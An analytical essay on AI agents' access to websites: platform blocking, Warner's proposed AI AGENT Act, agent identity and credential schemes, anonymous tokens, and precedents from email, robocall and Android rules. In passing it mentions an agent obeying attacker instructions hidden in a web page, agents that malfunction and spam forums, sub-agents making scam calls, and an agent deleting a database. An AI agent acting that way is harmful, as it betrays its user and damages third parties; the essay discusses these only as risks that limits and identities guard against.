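**Server costs** can be a problem even when few people use agents. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5 of every 100 shoppers switch to such an agent, traffic rises from 100 units to 95 + 5 × 20 = 195. The 20-fold estimate comes from companies with an interest in the dispute, but a shop whose traffic nearly doubled would have good reason to act. Because it could limit how fast agents make requests or charge them for heavy use, the principle would allow restrictions but probably not a ban.

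Lost advertising revenue is a harder case. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting it is a good reason to block agents, since people may lawfully use ad blockers. That seems right for a giant retailer, but a local news site that depends on advertising could go out of business if most of its readers sent agents instead. Pattison and colleagues expect licences and small payments by agents to replace some of the lost income, and would allow restrictions based on cost in the meantime. People will dispute how much of a site's lost income counts as a cost.

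**Scraping in disguise** is a danger because there is so much scraping. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on Cloudflare's data, that crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. If scrapers could pass as agents, most of the traffic let in by a rule admitting agents would be scraping.

Pattison and colleagues answer that sites could block scrapers that fail to identify themselves, and that an agent which also gathers training data exceeds what its user authorised. This deals with crawlers that have no user, but it works less well when an agent finds a kettle for a real user while its developer keeps a copy of every page, because the site can't see the copying. Comet routinely sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, so a site has to trust Perplexity, or somebody who can inspect those servers, about what happens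 to the screenshots afterwards.

The **property rights** objection challenges the basis of the delegation principle. Platforms own their servers and set the conditions of access. If one condition is that customers use the platform themselves, they may have no right of access to delegate to an agent. Platforms can similarly forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend gets something they would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent would never have been a paying customer. But the agent's developer may well be a competitor, and it gains from every purchase that makes its product more useful.

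They have a better reply in the law's treatment of screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site, whether or not its owner approves. It shows that owners' control over the means of access is limited, but it doesn't settle where the limit should be. That probably depends on how much people need the platform. A firm that can't reach its customers without a dominant marketplace has a strong claim to an explanation when the marketplace blocks its agent. The owner of a model railway forum should be able to exclude agents simply because the members dislike them.

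**Human-only spaces** are an exception Pattison and colleagues accept. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers soon flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent does little damage, but hundreds could produce more text than volunteers can check. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles because the harm is clear.

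They want such exceptions to be rare and concretely justified. A site might meet this standard by setting separate rules for reading and writing, since an agent that looks up a fact on Wikipedia gives its editors nothing to review. Separate rules would also make it harder to use an exception as a pretext for blocking competitors. A shop could hardly claim that it keeps agents off its product pages to protect human conversation, but it might have a case for keeping them out of its customer reviews.

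Somebody has to decide in each of these cases whether a restriction is proportionate. If the platform decides, the principle adds little to the discretion the platform already has. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could make some of these decisions under existing law, which forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A platform that sells subscriptions as full access while quietly slowing down its customers' agents might be deceiving those customers. But the commission can't create a general right of access for agents by itself, so Pattison and colleagues also look to legislation.

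### Would the AI AGENT Act remove a gatekeeper?

Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (S. 5051) is the most direct attempt to write such rules. He released a draft on 29 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large platforms to open an interface to outside agents and report any refusals, and agent companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission to use the interface. The bill was still in committee when the firm wrote about it.

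If the bill covered Amazon, it would largely reverse the positions in the Comet dispute. Amazon would have to justify refusing a registered agent, whereas today the company it excludes must find legal grounds to complain. Perplexity could not claim the law's benefits while hiding its agent.

However, an interface gives a platform new ways to favour its own products. The platform could make the interface slow, leave out delivery dates or let it break every few weeks, while giving its own agent complete data. The commission would not learn of this from reports of refusals, because the platform has refused nobody. It would have to compare the data that outside agents and the platform's own agent receive, which requires engineers as well as lawyers.

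Limiting the duties to large platforms spares small sites the expense of building an interface, and customers can usually avoid small sites more easily than large ones. But a platform's size doesn't always reflect how much people depend on it. A booking system that handles appointments for all the doctors in one region might have few users by national standards, but its patients would have nowhere else to send their agents.

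Registration gives the state power over agent companies. Suppose that ten platforms of equal size each decide which agents to admit. An agent company loses a tenth of the market if one platform refuses it. If all ten must instead admit registered agents and may refuse the rest, no single platform can shut out a registered company, but a company that the commission removes from the register could lose the whole market at once.

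How much this matters depends on what registration involves. If a company only has to give its name and address, the commission has little discretion, and the register mainly helps people find out whom to sue. If the commission can refuse a company because it judges its agents unsafe, registration becomes a licence. A licence could protect users from careless providers and give someone the authority to check whether an agent company is quietly collecting training data. It would also let a government pressure a company whose agents it disliked for reasons unrelated to safety.

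This might still do better on the tests of discretion and contest, because a public body that must follow published rules and defend its decisions before a judge is easier to challenge than a company that can rewrite its terms of service overnight. It would do worse on the test of exit, because an agent company refused by one shop can try another but has no alternative to the commission. Removal from the register would therefore need stronger safeguards than a single platform's refusal, including written reasons and an appeal decided before a small company runs out of money.

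Registration also poses a problem for people who run their own agents. Pattison and colleagues mention OpenClaw, a tool for setting up an agent that controls a browser where the user is already logged in. Someone who does this at home has no agent company to register. If the law requires registration for access, that person must either register like a business or go without the interface, leaving the platform free to block the agent. The bill could then open the large platforms to Meta's and OpenAI's agents while excluding people who depend on neither company.

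## Agent identity requirements and surveillance

The register in Senator Warner's bill would list the companies that provide agents. Other identity requirements would identify the software, the individual agent or the person it acts for. An identity that narrows down who is responsible is more useful after something goes wrong, but it usually also reveals more about the person the agent acts for.

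### Four things an identity can name

When the traveller's agent asks for the railway's ticket page, the railway could demand any of four identities before it answers.

| What the identity names | What a defender can do with it | What others learn about the principal |
|---|---|---|
| The software, such as a browsing product and its version | Refuse a version with a known flaw | Little, unless few people use it |
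| The running instance, such as one session | Stop one faulty agent and leave the rest alone | What that agent did elsewhere, if sites compare records |
| The agent company | Report a fault, demand a repair or sue | Which service the person uses |
| The principal | Bill, ban or sue the person responsible | Who the person is |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two copies of a model have the same identity at the software level even if their instructions make them behave differently. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results, but a card does not prove that the model someone is dealing with is the one it describes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using the program file itself as the identity and tying it to the person who runs it with a biometric check, so that nobody could secretly swap the code.

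*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, roughly each chat session, a unique ID with information attached, such as safety certificates or past incidents. Suppose an agent is gathering recommendations for its user when it malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block it, but the agent can move on to the next one. If it presents the same ID everywhere, the forums can report that ID to the company that runs the agent, which can shut down that session without disturbing its other customers.

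IDs could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates. In another scenario from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, an agent sets up several sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the linked IDs back to the user. They concede that the police could probably have traced network addresses instead, so the IDs would mainly save time. A scammer could also run agents without IDs, unless telephone services required them.

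Sites can use an agent's ID to share information about an honest user, just as they can about a faulty agent, even if the ID is a random string that doesn't name anybody. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare this to cookies. An assistant that books, buys and reads for the same person for months leaves a long record, and the times and details may be enough to identify them. If somebody steals the ID, the record will point to the wrong person, who may not have the expertise to show that the ID system failed.

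Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define identity binding as linking an agent to a legally recognised person or company. They stress that the name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a lawsuit, much as anyone can read a car's licence plate but few can look up the driver. But they warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. They don't think binding suits every use of agents.

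Someone also has to vouch for the information in an agent's ID. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often did none of the checks it claimed to do. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than others, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. A badly run certifier for agents could leave a defence weaker than it would be without certificates.

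### A delegated credential from login to revocation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a credential that names both the agent and its principal. It extends OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many buttons that let people log in to one site with an account from another. For the traveller, it would work as follows:

1. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about the traveller.
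2. The traveller registers the agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent. The agent company could do this automatically.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits, for example one train ticket to Lyon, at most 80 euros, valid until midnight.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the railway, which checks them with the provider and compares the purchase with the limits.
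5. The railway records what the agent did. The token can include an address to which it should send a copy of the record.
6. The token expires at midnight. If the traveller cancels it earlier, the railway can find out by checking a revocation address.

The limits protect the traveller as well as the railway. If the agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, it might buy the wrong ticket, but it can't spend 800 euros at any site that enforces the token. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable for setting these limits, so they suggest that a model translate the instructions into strict rules for the user to review.

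These limits don't depend on anyone watching the traveller, but the checks do create places where someone could.

| Step | Who can link the traveller's activity | Who can shut the traveller out |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The provider learns when the traveller is active | The provider can close the account |
| Registration | The provider learns which agent the traveller uses | The provider can refuse the agent |
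| Presentation | The provider learns which site the agent is visiting | The provider can reject the tokens everywhere, and the railway can refuse them at its own site |
| Logging | Anyone who collects records from several sites can match them | Nobody directly |
| Revocation | Whoever runs the revocation address may learn which sites ask | Whoever controls revocation can cancel the token |

The provider appears in most rows. In a month it might see the same person's agent at a bank, a clinic and a trade union. South and colleagues call this a potential single point of surveillance. If the provider gives every site a different pseudonym for the traveller, the sites can no longer easily match their records, but the provider still knows which pseudonyms are the traveller's.

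The provider's power to exclude is just as broad. If it closes a user's account, the user loses access to every site that accepts only that provider, whereas a traveller refused by the railway loses access only to that railway. South and colleagues suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could act as providers for their own agents. That would be convenient, since users already have accounts with them, but one company would then supply the agent, vouch for its user and see where both go.

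The main alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that users keep and show directly. A site can check the signature without asking the issuer, and the user can reveal only the facts the site needs. But South and colleagues note that developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, including revocation. One compromise would be credentials that expire after one day. The issuer would learn that the traveller renews every morning but not where the agent goes, and a thief could use a stolen credential for a day at most. The issuer could still exclude the traveller by refusing the next renewal.

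Delegation is harder when agents pass work to other agents. Each handover should narrow what the next agent may do, so that it can't gain powers the traveller never granted. Otsuka and colleagues found that existing protocols manage one handover well, but that no standard in use can verify a longer chain.

### What monitoring adds

Sites learn a lot about agents that present no credentials. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that defenders combine signals such as the network address and browser name into fingerprints, and that a site can use the same fingerprints to target advertising. A network that protects many sites can match the fingerprints across them and, if it decrypts the traffic, read what an agent types into a form.

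Agent companies can see even more because they receive the user's instructions. A railway learns that somebody bought a ticket to Lyon, but the agent company may also learn that the trip is for a job interview and that the traveller wants to keep it from their boss. Screenshots, like those that Comet sends to Perplexity, can show the company whatever else is on the page.

An agent's history can help defenders see what the agent is trying to do, but the best evidence of harmful intent is often the most private information the agent handles. Chan, Kolt and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that reads an agent's history, checks that nobody has hijacked the agent and adds a certificate to its ID. They note that the third party would see the whole history, and that researchers still need to find ways to do such checks privately.

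A government can obtain the records without monitoring anyone itself. In the scam-call scenario, the police get a warrant for the agent companies' logs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also warn that an overreaching government could force a company to identify the users of particular agents. Both examples are hypothetical, but they fit Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

How much a state can obtain depends heavily on how long companies keep their records. If an agent's credentials are checked on ten visits a day and the provider keeps its logs for a year, a single order can uncover 3,650 visits. If the provider deletes its logs after a week, it can hand over records of only 70. Short retention also makes it harder to investigate an intrusion that nobody noticed for months, so defenders have good reason to want logs kept longer.

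### How a token can prove a check without naming anyone

Privacy Pass lets a client, such as a browser or an agent, prove that it has passed some check without revealing who it is. Four parties take part. The attester checks the client, the issuer signs tokens for clients that pass, the client stores and spends the tokens, and the site, which the standard calls the origin, accepts them. One organisation may play several of these roles. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe the exchange:

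1. The client visits the site, which asks for a token from a particular issuer.
2. If the client has no suitable token, the attester checks it. The client might have to solve a puzzle or prove that it runs on a genuine device.
3. The client sends the issuer a request for a token.
4. The issuer answers, and the client computes the finished token from the answer.
5. The client gives the token to the site.
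6. The site checks that the right issuer made it and that nobody has spent it before.

The issuer and the site can't match the request to the finished token, even if they work together. One way to achieve this is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number that the client has disguised. A toy example with very small numbers shows why it works. All results are remainders after division by 55, and a signature on a number is its cube root in this arithmetic. Anybody can cube a number to check a signature, but only the issuer knows the secret that lets it find cube roots. (With numbers this small anyone could find them by trial and error, which is why real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

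The client picks the number 7 for its token and 3 to disguise it. It multiplies 7 by 3³ = 27, which gives 189, or 24 after removing multiples of 55. The issuer receives 24 and returns its cube root, 29. The client divides 29 by 3, which in this arithmetic gives 28, because 3 × 28 = 84 = 55 + 29. The finished token is the pair 7 and 28. The site cubes 28 and gets 7, which confirms that the signature is genuine.

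The issuer saw only 24 and 29, and the site saw only 7 and 28. Even if they compare notes, they can't tell whether the two pairs belong together. The issuer's pair would fit another client's token, 8 and 2, equally well, since that client could have used 42 as its disguise. In the full system every request fits every token in this way, so no amount of computing power could match them from the numbers alone.

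Other information can still identify the client. If the traveller collects a token at 15:07 and spends it at 15:08, the times may be enough when few others are doing the same. Using the same network address both times may also identify the client. Davidson and colleagues warn that sites could also misuse issuer keys, since a key used for only one client would identify that client. Anonymity therefore depends on many clients looking alike.

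### What anonymous tokens can and can't limit

If an issuer gives each client 100 tokens a day and a site requires one token per request, a client can make at most 100 requests a day at that site, however many agents it uses. This limit works well against floods of spam or scraping, but it does little to stop an agent that needs only one request to do serious damage.

Cloudflare says its infrastructure handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' IP addresses. It also describes two practical weaknesses of the tokens. If a client receives 100 tokens, for example, and misbehaves after its first visit, nobody can cancel the remaining 99. Each visit also uses up a token, so busy clients have to keep fetching new ones.

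Engineers are working on successors. Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials would let a client fetch one credential and derive many unlinkable proofs from it, up to a limit. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, a client could prove that it has a good history with a service without revealing which customer it is. Another idea is for the site to return a token to a client that behaved well, and for the issuer to require that token before issuing more. A badly behaved client would run out of tokens without anyone learning its identity.

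*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies these methods to bots and agents. The design would let sites limit how many requests a bot makes, or admit only bots that meet some condition. But sites would have to give up some controls, including allowlists, blocklists and audits of a particular bot's behaviour, according to the July 2026 version of the IETF draft. Cloudflare could not revoke an anonymous bot's trusted status, because it would not know which bot it was. Whether that is desirable depends on how much one trusts whoever keeps the list.

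### Why the choice of issuers is a point of control

An anonymous token hides the client's identity but not the issuer's. The site chooses which issuers to accept, and each issuer decides what checks a client must pass. A client that can't satisfy any accepted issuer is therefore shut out, no matter how private the system is.

Apple's Private Access Tokens, deployed in 2022, show that a system can protect privacy without being open. They use the Privacy Pass protocol, so sites can't link a user's visits. *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, credits the tokens with protecting privacy but objects that they rely on device attestation, in which the hardware maker confirms that a device runs approved software. A site that requires such a token in effect requires its visitors to accept Apple's rules about software. The paper adds that having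 few parties who can vouch for users means "concentrating control in the hands of a few".

As with screens, more issuers would help only if their checks differ. If every issuer requires a recent phone, they will all reject someone with an old one.

New issuers also have trouble getting started, which Cloudflare attributes partly to unlinkability, the feature that protects users' privacy. Suppose a public library starts issuing tokens and a few go to spammers. A site can stop accepting the library's tokens, but it can't tell the library which members sent the spam. This helps established issuers with a good reputation keep their advantage.

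In June 2026 Cloudflare and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox began backing PACT, a proposed system that TechSpot (2026) compares to a reusable, private version of the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. It would show a site that someone has vouched for a visitor without revealing who the visitor is or who vouched for them. Mozilla wants any site to be able to vouch for users, and other sites to decide which of those sites to trust. If the system achieves that, it would weaken Apple's kind of control. It would also give browser makers a new role, since Cloudflare wants browsers to be able to restrict sites that demand too much proof.

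Cloudflare also acknowledges the danger that a system for proving properties can turn into one for requiring them. A site that now requires proof of a solved puzzle could require proof of an Apple or Google account next year. The company's proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still get onto the web. It says development should stop if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works. The test is good, but Cloudflare doesn't say who would apply it, and by the time the system failed the test, many sites would depend on it. Cloudflare justifies going ahead by arguing that sites already restrict access and that the alternatives (fingerprinting and compulsory accounts) are worse for privacy.

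### One credential per person

A spammer who can pass a puzzle a thousand times can collect a thousand batches of tokens. Personhood credentials are meant to prevent this. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines them by two requirements. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the person uses it under a different pseudonym at every service, so that the services and the issuer can't link the pseudonyms even if they work together. The issuer could be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, or a private body, and it need not use biometrics.

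People could use the credentials to vouch for their agents. A marketplace would learn that a real person stands behind an agent, but not who that person is. If the agent cheats and the person does nothing about it, the marketplace can suspend the person's pseudonym, and the person can't come back under a new one. Someone suspended by mistake would also be locked out, whereas today they can often open another account.

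Having several issuers weakens the limit on accounts per person. If five issuers each give a person one credential and a site accepts all five, that person can open five accounts. A site that accepts only one issuer can hold each person to one account, but that issuer can then exclude people from the site. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers and a cap on the total number of credentials per person. That seems right for most purposes, since a spammer with five accounts is far less of a nuisance than one with five thousand.

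Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, recognise that credential issuers and large services could gain too much power, and they call for audits and democratic oversight. They also explain why a voluntary scheme may not stay voluntary. Suppose a site receives 1,000 agents, of which 10 are harmful. If 950 of the 990 harmless agents obtain credentials, only 40 harmless agents and the 10 harmful ones remain unverified, so the harmful share of unverified agents rises from 1% to 20%. The site then has more reason to refuse all unverified agents, including the 40 harmless ones, whose behaviour hasn't changed.

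### Who is asking for agent identities in 2026

Payment companies have an interest in identifying agents, because somebody has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several of their systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Some of this is called Know Your Agent, after the Know Your Customer checks that banks carry out. The company Vouched, for example, sells a Know Your Agent platform that applies similar checks to software.

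Requiring identification at checkout takes away little privacy, since a card payment already identifies the payer. The greater risk is that a card network could become a gatekeeper. Few shops could turn away Visa's cardholders without losing too much business, so if Visa admitted only agents from approved companies, it could decide which agents can buy things.

*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for agents in August 2026. He was talking about the government's own systems, where agents handle sensitive data and agencies have no shared way to identify them. His office planned to start testing tools that autumn.

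The argument for agent IDs is strong inside an organisation. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, and 45.6% let them share access keys. If ten agents share a key and one deletes a database, nobody can tell from the log which one did it. An employer can fix this by giving each agent its own ID, without excluding anyone from the web, so Cossa's proposal lends little support to an ID requirement for the public.

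Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources up to April 2026 and found no standard that covers an agent's identity from issue to retirement. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper without practical guidance, and the security sections of an IETF draft on agent identity were still blank.

Government rules mostly concern disclosure. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act would tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not whose it is. The EU is also introducing digital identity wallets, but for citizens rather than agents. China requires labels on AI-generated content and has drafted rules that would prohibit using virtual humans to get past authentication.

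None of these is an identity requirement for agents in general, but a state that identifies people online hardly needs one. Adler and colleagues report that in 2024 China's Ministry of Public Security and Cyberspace Administration proposed a national system to connect online activity with people's legal identities. An agent that logs in to an account covered by such a system would be traceable to its principal without an ID of its own.

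### A dissident, an undocumented worker and a hobbyist

The effects of an identity requirement are easiest to see for people who have good reasons, or no way, to avoid complying with it.

A dissident might use an agent to collect public contracts and post evidence of corruption. A credential that names the dissident would be dangerous even if only an intermediary could read the name, because the government might control the intermediary. A signature from the foreign company that provides the agent would reveal much less, as long as the company resists demands for its logs. Anonymous tokens would protect the dissident better still, but they don't hide a network address or a recognisable writing style. Adler and colleagues add that a hostile government could keep dissidents from getting credentials, and that readers might then dismiss their unverified posts as disinformation.

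An undocumented worker may want an agent to look for jobs, translate a lease or find a clinic. An anonymous credential hides how the worker uses it later, but getting one may require appearing in person or showing a document, and someone who fears deportation may not want to do that at a government office. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification. They also suggest that a personhood credential might be easier to get than an official digital identity for online transactions, which some 3.3 billion people lack. For the undocumented worker, that depends on whether sites accept an issuer that doesn't ask about immigration status, such as a community organisation that knows its members.

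The hobbyist can prove their identity and has no reason to hide it, but runs an open-weight model on a home-built computer to watch the prices of second-hand synthesisers, so no agent company can issue an instance ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues expect that such users could be locked out of services or forced to use a company's agent. They suggest a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. The hobbyist could also sign requests with a key published on a personal website, although few sites would recognise it. Device attestation would probably fail on a home-built machine. If the program file served as the agent's identity, as *Binding Agent ID* proposes, the hobbyist would need a new one after every change to the code.

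The same remedy doesn't help all three. A place to register would help the hobbyist, who is willing to give a name, but not the dissident. Tokens earned by solving puzzles would suit the dissident and the worker, and the hobbyist could solve a few puzzles by hand and pass the tokens to the agent. But AI systems can also solve many of these puzzles, which is one reason sites want stronger checks.

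### Identity does not reveal intent

Critics object that these schemes solve the wrong problem. According to the summary of *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026), an identity layer shows who is knocking but not whether to open the door. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Agents from a well-known company can do harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and an attacker who hijacks an honest person's agent also gets that person's credentials.

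Identity matters most after entry, when a site wants to ban someone or recover its losses, although the objection is right about entry itself. Whether this deters people depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose a ticket tout earns 200 euros from each account before the site bans it. If a new account needs only a free email address, the tout will open another. If it needs a personhood credential, and renting one from a stranger costs 250 euros, each new account loses 50 euros. The cost of replacing the identity stops the tout, so the site doesn't need to learn the tout's name.

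That cost is too small to deter more serious harm. A thief who expects to steal 50,000 euros will pay 250 for a credential. To get the money back, the victim needs the thief's name and a court that can make the thief repay it. A thief in a country that won't cooperate may not care about being named. Real names are therefore most useful where a single action can do great damage and the principal has something to lose, as with a large bank transfer by a registered firm.

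Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend something close to this. They would experiment with IDs for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with tighter limits on how much they can do. A bank could then insist on knowing who authorised a transfer, while a public archive would still serve the dissident's unidentified agent, but more slowly than agents with IDs.

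## What earlier identity rules for email, phone calls and apps did

Gmail often accepts messages from unidentified senders more slowly instead of refusing them, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues would treat unidentified agents in much the same way. Telephone regulators, Google's Android division and browser makers also enforce identity rules. These rules have affected millions of senders, callers, developers and websites, so they provide some evidence on whether identity checks shift control to whoever runs them.

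### Authentication rules for email

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a fraudster can easily pose as a bank. Mail providers first responded with blocklists of network addresses that had sent spam. Many providers consult the same lists, so one entry can cut a small organisation off from much of the world's email, even if a previous user of its network address sent the spam.

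Three standards now let the owner of a domain vouch for its mail. With SPF, the owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and the receiving server checks that signature against a public key, much as Web Bot Auth does for agents. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one SPF or DKIM verified, and lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

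Domain owners could ignore these standards until the largest mailbox providers insisted on them. Google first required all mail to Gmail addresses to be authenticated in some way. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. If a bulk sender's mail fails the SPF check, Gmail slows it down and returns an error code that identifies the problem.

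Valimail, which sells email authentication, relays Google's results for 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer. If both figures describe the same mail, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Valimail also observed 2.5 million domains adopting authentication or DMARC policies in the first 60 days of that year. Two companies had apparently led many organisations to reconfigure their domains within weeks, though no law required it.

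These figures measure compliance, not abuse, since a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it. Authentication lets a provider track each domain's reputation, so it can block one abusive sender without blocking everyone else on the same server. That should reduce both spam and false positives, but a fall in unauthenticated mail doesn't measure either effect.

The rules seem to have put little burden on small senders. Mailgun, an email delivery company, found that many low-volume senders had hardly anything to change, although 36.9% of the senders it surveyed had not heard of the requirements. The threshold for bulk senders is not exact. Marcel Becker of Yahoo told senders not to rely on a particular number, and said any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender. People who run their own mail server have a harder time, because Google slows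 mail from servers whose network address has no matching entry in the internet's directory of names, and often only the internet provider can create that entry.

### Did spam defence concentrate email?

Far fewer organisations run their own mail servers than ten years ago. Using archived records, Berezin (2026) found that among those of the million most popular domains that receive email, the share running their own servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% by 18 July 2026. Google now receives the mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%.

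The 2024 rules can't have started the move to large mail providers, because *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) had already documented the growing dominance of a few providers over the previous four years. The share of domains with their own server fell by about two percentage points a year on average. It fell by half a point in the month before Berezin's July count, a faster pace, but one month is too short to show that the new rules sped up the decline. Blocklists and spam filters are much older than 2016, though, so they may have pushed people towards large providers all along.

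Price and convenience would probably have made email more concentrated even without spam, since services that have no spam to filter have become concentrated too. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* cites research showing that a few cloud companies handle a disproportionate share of domain-name lookups, and that market forces have driven independent web hosts onto shared infrastructure.

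Spam defence makes it harder to run a mail server, because the owner has to filter incoming mail and get other servers to accept outgoing mail. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) observes that people pay somebody else when a task isn't easy. But an organisation that only wanted help with spam could keep its own mailboxes and hire a company such as Proofpoint to filter its mail. Berezin found Proofpoint filtering mail for only 1.9% of domains, and some of those probably have their mailboxes with Google or Microsoft anyway. Most organisations that moved evidently wanted the full service, including storage, calendars and shared documents.

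Small mail hosts have also survived. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) looked at 30 million domains, most of them much less popular than Berezin's. It found about three quarters of the market divided among hundreds of regional registrars, hosting companies and organisations that run their own servers, probably because small businesses get email bundled with their website. Three of the ten largest providers were German hosting companies. Regional hosts can evidently meet the authentication rules for their customers, so the rules don't force everyone to use Google or Microsoft. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) found that regional providers in many countries also rival the global companies in serving websites.

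Price and convenience therefore probably explain more of the concentration than spam defence does. But all of these figures count domains, and gmail.com is one domain however many people have an address there. A choir whose members use Gmail has to meet Google's requirements whoever hosts the choir's own email. Google's power over senders comes from having so many recipients, and the authentication rules relied on that power more than they created it.

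### Caller ID and the robocall database

Fraudsters can also fake the number that appears when they call. To counter this, the US required large carriers to adopt a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN by mid-2021. The caller's phone company signs a statement of how confident it is that the caller may use the number. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can label or block a suspicious call.

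A fraudster who rents a real number can still get the highest rating, since the signature covers the number and not what the caller says. Older telephone equipment can also lose the signature. The scheme's main weakness, however, is that it relies on the caller's own phone company to check the caller carefully, even though that company earns money from the call.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, therefore put pressure on the phone companies as well. It requires them to file a plan against illegal robocalls in its Robocall Mitigation Database. In Compliance's *FCC Updates Robocall Mitigation Database to Remove Non-Compliant Operators* describes the database, which dates from 2020, as a way to promote transparency. The database also works as an allowlist, because phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed in it. Removing a company therefore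 effectively disconnects it from the US phone network, according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

On 6 August 2025 the FCC (2025) removed 185 companies. They had not fixed deficient filings despite repeated warnings, and had apparently either taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigate them. On 25 August the FCC removed more than 1,200 others for breaking the rule that filings must be kept accurate, which a company can break without carrying an illegal call.

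STIR/SHAKEN had not solved the robocall problem in its first four years. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, called robocalls "an all-too-common frustration" when announcing the removals, according to Briefly's *FCC Removes More Than 1,200 Providers From Robocall Mitigation Database*. The number of companies removed doesn't measure how many robocalls stopped. Fraudsters who lose one phone company can look for another, although each round of removals leaves them fewer careless companies to choose from.

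Most of the removed companies must have been small, because the United States doesn't have 1,200 large ones. The filing rules took effect in February 2024, and MS Law Group's *FCC Cracks Down on VSPs* (2025) reports that the FCC gave 2,411 companies until the end of that year to correct their filings. If all the companies removed in August were among them, more than half of the 2,411 lost access. Removed companies can return once they comply. Their customers may have had much less notice than the companies did, since other carriers had two business days to stop accepting a removed company's calls, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes 185 deficient RMD certifications* (2025).

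Before the database, each carrier could decide whose calls to accept. Now every carrier must refuse calls from any company the FCC removes from the database, so the power to exclude a company has moved to the FCC. The large carriers gained little discretion from the change, because they must follow the FCC's decisions too.

### Google's register of Android developers

Android phones, unlike iPhones, have traditionally let their owners install apps from any source, a practice called sideloading. This lets a criminal publish a malicious app under an invented name and, once someone detects it, return under another. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity with Google and register their apps, including those they distribute outside Google's store. Certified Android phones, which come with Google's services, would no longer install unregistered apps in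 the normal way.

Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) justifies requiring developers to identify themselves with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how rare malware is on Google Play. If one in a million installs there were malicious, a rate 90 times higher would still be only about one in 11,000. Google Play reviews apps as well as identifying developers, so the comparison can't show how much identification achieves by itself.

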